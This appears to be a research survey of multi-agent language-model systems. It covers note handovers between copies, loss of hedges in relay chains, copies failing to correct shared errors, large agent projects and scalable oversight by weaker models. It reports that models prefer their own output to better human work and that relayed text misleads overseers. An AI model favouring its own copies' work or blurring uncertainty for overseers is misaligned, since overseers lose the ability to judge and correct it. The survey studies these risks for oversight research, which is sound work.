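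*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested this with 56 small text games whose rules the players had to discover. In one game, two lamps show how to set two dials. Pressing one button starts an operation, which the player must finish with another button within three moves or the game ends. Nothing on the screen explains this. Players score from zero to five. The starting position changes each time, so players benefit from knowing the rules but not from memorizing a route.

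In one arrangement, a single agent played the game eight times and remembered everything. In another, eight copies each played once and left the next copy a note of at most 300 characters. Models given a 300-character note by the game's designer nearly always came close to a perfect score, so the limit left enough room to explain the rules.

All six models did worse in the chain. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, averaged 4.57 over its last four games with full memory and 4.12 in the chain. For four of the models, a chain of eight learned about as much as a single agent did in four games.

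Liu then varied what the agents could see. On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most, its average scores were:

| What the player had | Score |
|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length written from the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record of earlier games | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of earlier games | 4.24 |

A new copy with the full record did as well as the agent that had played the games, so changing the agent did no harm. Shortening the record once lowered the score by 0.82, and writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.82. March and Simon's uncertainty absorption therefore seems to happen among copies too, even though they have no conflict of interest that could explain it.

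The cause was mostly what the note writers had not yet worked out. A player might notice something odd that would make sense only alongside an observation from another game. If the note left it out, nobody could connect the two. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes kept a correct fact 89 percent of the time and repeated a wrong one 60 percent of the time, but a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14 percent of the time.

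Better instructions for writing the notes hardly helped. On the same ten games, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.57 when Liu asked for a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, and 1.98 when Liu asked it to revise the old note. Raising the limit to 1,500 characters increased the score to 3.83. This is some evidence against relying on procedure, although Liu tried only a few instructions and didn't train the models to follow them.

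GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing in games it could work out within two attempts. The loss was largest in games a model could only just learn, which were harder games for stronger models. The games are artificial, and Liu doesn't claim the loss would be the same size in real work. But people most want help with tasks at the edge of what a model can do, which is where the chains did badly.

The remedy is to give whoever writes a summary the original record. In a question tree, pointers could provide it. But the worker would then have a long record to read instead of just one subquestion and a few short answers, and anyone checking the summary might have to read the record as well.

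Retelling also changes how certain a claim sounds. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a made-up news story about library renovations through a chain of 100 copies of Gemini 3 Flash, each of which had to share the important parts with the next. On average, 8.8 of the story's 26 details survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 handovers.

The city's name always survived, but each handover removed half of the remaining hedges. At that rate, about 6 percent would be left after the four handovers in the transit tree. In the original story, a councilman warns that the budget is likely to increase and cites a parks project that went 40 percent over budget. A reader at the end of the chain would probably still learn the price of the renovations but might never see the warning.

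Confident statements changed as well. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very cautious to absolutely certain. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness, and all ended up close to 4.4. An overseer reading the final versions could hardly tell which had started out cautious.

People who read the relayed texts found them more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts. This is direct and discouraging evidence about the overseer, because the readers trusted the text more after it had lost information they needed.

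The copies were told to share only the important parts, so a different instruction might have preserved more. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that stricter instructions and less random output reduced the distortion in chains of translations but didn't eliminate it.

### Whether copies catch each other's mistakes

To correct a mistake that comes naturally to the model, at least one copy has to disagree and the others have to take notice.

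Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 failed discussions between agents on subjects including medicine, finance and coding. Failures to correct errors or reach a sound decision were more common than isolated mistakes in the first round. Many problems appeared only after the agents had seen each other's answers. In some discussions, one agent had the right answer and the group ignored it. Pitre and colleagues looked only at failures, so their figures don't show how often discussion helps.

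*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two examples from forecasting. In one, criticism from the other agents eliminated a minority view. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Collecting separate votes before the discussion would help with the first problem but not the second, where every voter would rely on the same report, which contained no real evidence.

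Poor checking often accompanies failure, but it is hard to tell how much of the failure it causes. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), agents using Gemini 3 Flash approved something wrong in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones. Part of that gap is inevitable, since a failed run usually contains more wrong work for an agent to approve.

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. The models preferred their own output to better work by people. Epoch AI didn't test teams of copies, but a copy would probably prefer another copy's work for the same reasons. A hundred copies reviewing two answers could then all choose the worse one.

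Using different models could make their errors less alike, but some of the models may be weaker. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Mixed teams with a lead agent scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams of equals gained 2 points, largely because of their stronger members. These teams were searching for answers. Mixed teams might be more useful for reviewing answers, where an unusual objection can matter more than average skill.

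### A rewritten program and a search through DNA

Two projects from 2026 show what agents can do on a much larger scale, though neither had a comparison group. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and Claude finished the port in 11 days with one engineer supervising.

The engineer can't have judged the result by reading all of it, since that would have meant reading about 100 lines a minute for 11 eight-hour days. But a port begins with a working program, so anyone can run the old and new versions on the same input and compare what they do. Bun's tests automated many of these comparisons. The original program was also already divided into parts, and its developers had worked out how those parts should fit together.

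The tests showed the agents which changes had worked, as the clicking dials did for Simon's burglar, and gave the engineer a reason to trust code that nobody had read. They did neither for behavior that no test covered, so a security flaw that appears only with unusual input could survive even if every test passed. We can't tell how much of the success came from the tests and how much from Claude's skill without a second port for which the agents had no tests. To repeat the success on a new program, an overseer would first have to find someone, or something, to write equally good tests.

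In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that scientists use to edit genes. The agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours, or about 20,000 hours in total, which is ten years of full-time work for one person. A search like this is easy to divide because what one agent finds in one stretch of DNA rarely changes what another should look for elsewhere.

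It is less clear who decided what to look for. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Anthropic said it hadn't trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't see them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) in *The New York Times*.

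If people told the agents what kind of system to look for, the case resembles the Towers of Hanoi, with many copies carrying out a plan that someone else supplied. If the agents chose the target themselves, the case is much better evidence that they can also find the right questions. The public accounts don't make clear which happened. The system's function was still unknown in early October, so even experts could not yet say how important the discovery was.

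### What a weaker overseer could judge

Meyerson and colleagues suggest that dividing work into tiny steps would make AI systems safer, since people could audit each step and no agent would see enough to do much harm. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it. The researchers knew the right move at every step, so no overseer had to judge an answer without knowing whether it was correct.

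Kim and colleagues tested teams in which weaker models led stronger ones. With Anthropic's models, a weak lead agent with strong workers succeeded on 42 percent of web research tasks, compared with 32 percent when all the agents were strong. With OpenAI's and Google's models, mixed teams with a lead agent did worse than teams of strong models. In all three families, strong workers under a weak lead did better than weak workers under a strong one.

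A less capable model can therefore sometimes coordinate more capable ones. But a manager can run a team well without being able to tell when its members are wrong. The team's score doesn't measure how many mistakes were caught by the lead agent, and none of the workers had instructions to deceive the lead agent.

The 2021 book summaries came closer to the problem of oversight, because people rated steps in the summary of a book they hadn't read. But a rater who sees only the summaries of two chapters can't tell that both leave out a murder. Someone still has to compare the final summary with the book to find out whether approving every step leads to a good one.

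*Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks* is a research plan, with no results yet, for studying whether a whole answer is aligned with what people want if all its pieces are. The plan is to train a model to split hard tasks into pieces that a weaker model can do and a person can judge. The model would receive a reward when the recombined answer is correct, so training, at least, would require tasks whose answers the researchers can already check.
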